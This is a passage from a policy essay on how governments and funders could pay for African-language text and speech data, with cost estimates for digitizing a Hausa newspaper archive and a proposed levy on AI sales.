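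Speakers who agree to a recording may also change their minds. At a workshop described in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, participants stressed that contributors need to be able to update their permissions as the uses of their data change. A dataset's distributor could keep a withdrawn recording from new users by deleting it from the current version, but it couldn't recall copies that companies had already downloaded.

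### Paying for text that anyone can use

Governments and foundations can also pay for text and release it to everyone, as the funders of the large African speech collections have done. India's Bhashini programme pays for speech and translation data in the country's official languages. Okorie and Marivate report that one open dataset, Kencorpus, had more than 500,000 downloads by 2024, although a download doesn't show that anyone built something with it.

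Digitizing old text is a cheap way to start. If scanning a page of the Kano newspaper and correcting the result cost $5, the whole archive would cost $48,000. Commissioning 10 million words of new Hausa at $0.15 a word would cost $1.5 million. The $50,000 that each small language would receive from the 5% reserve in the earlier example would be just enough to digitize the archive.

Paying for the scanning does not settle who owns the copyright. Nigeria would need a law allowing a public body to release works whose owners it had searched for and failed to find before a library could publish the text. The government could set aside part of the budget for heirs and promise to cover any claims against the library or its users. Without such a law, the money would be better spent on an archive with a known owner.

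Governments could pay rights holders a fixed price to release their text openly, and public broadcasters are the obvious candidates. If South Africa's government did this for the SABC's Zulu and Xhosa news text, staff there would no longer have to worry about giving away future income.

At the CIPIT workshop, Vukosi Marivate, who leads the Pretoria research group that asked for the SABC archive, warned that funders who insist on openness can make it harder for a project to sustain itself. A tax on AI sales would help, because foreign companies that used the data to win African customers would contribute to the budget for the next collection, whatever licence the data carried.

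A small levy could pay for a useful amount of text. The 1% charge on $20 million of Kenyan sales would raise $200,000 a year from one company, enough to commission about 1.3 million words at $0.15 a word. That is roughly as much Luo text as FineWeb2 contains. If the same sum were split among Kenya's newspapers as royalties, it might not pay for one reporter at each.

Politicians would control what the money buys, so a government could pay for its own speeches and leave out an opposition newspaper, or spend everything on the largest languages. The South African tests of software trained on government documents showed that official text is a poor substitute for ordinary writing. An independent board that included writers and speakers of each language could choose better, but it would still depend on the government to renew its budget.
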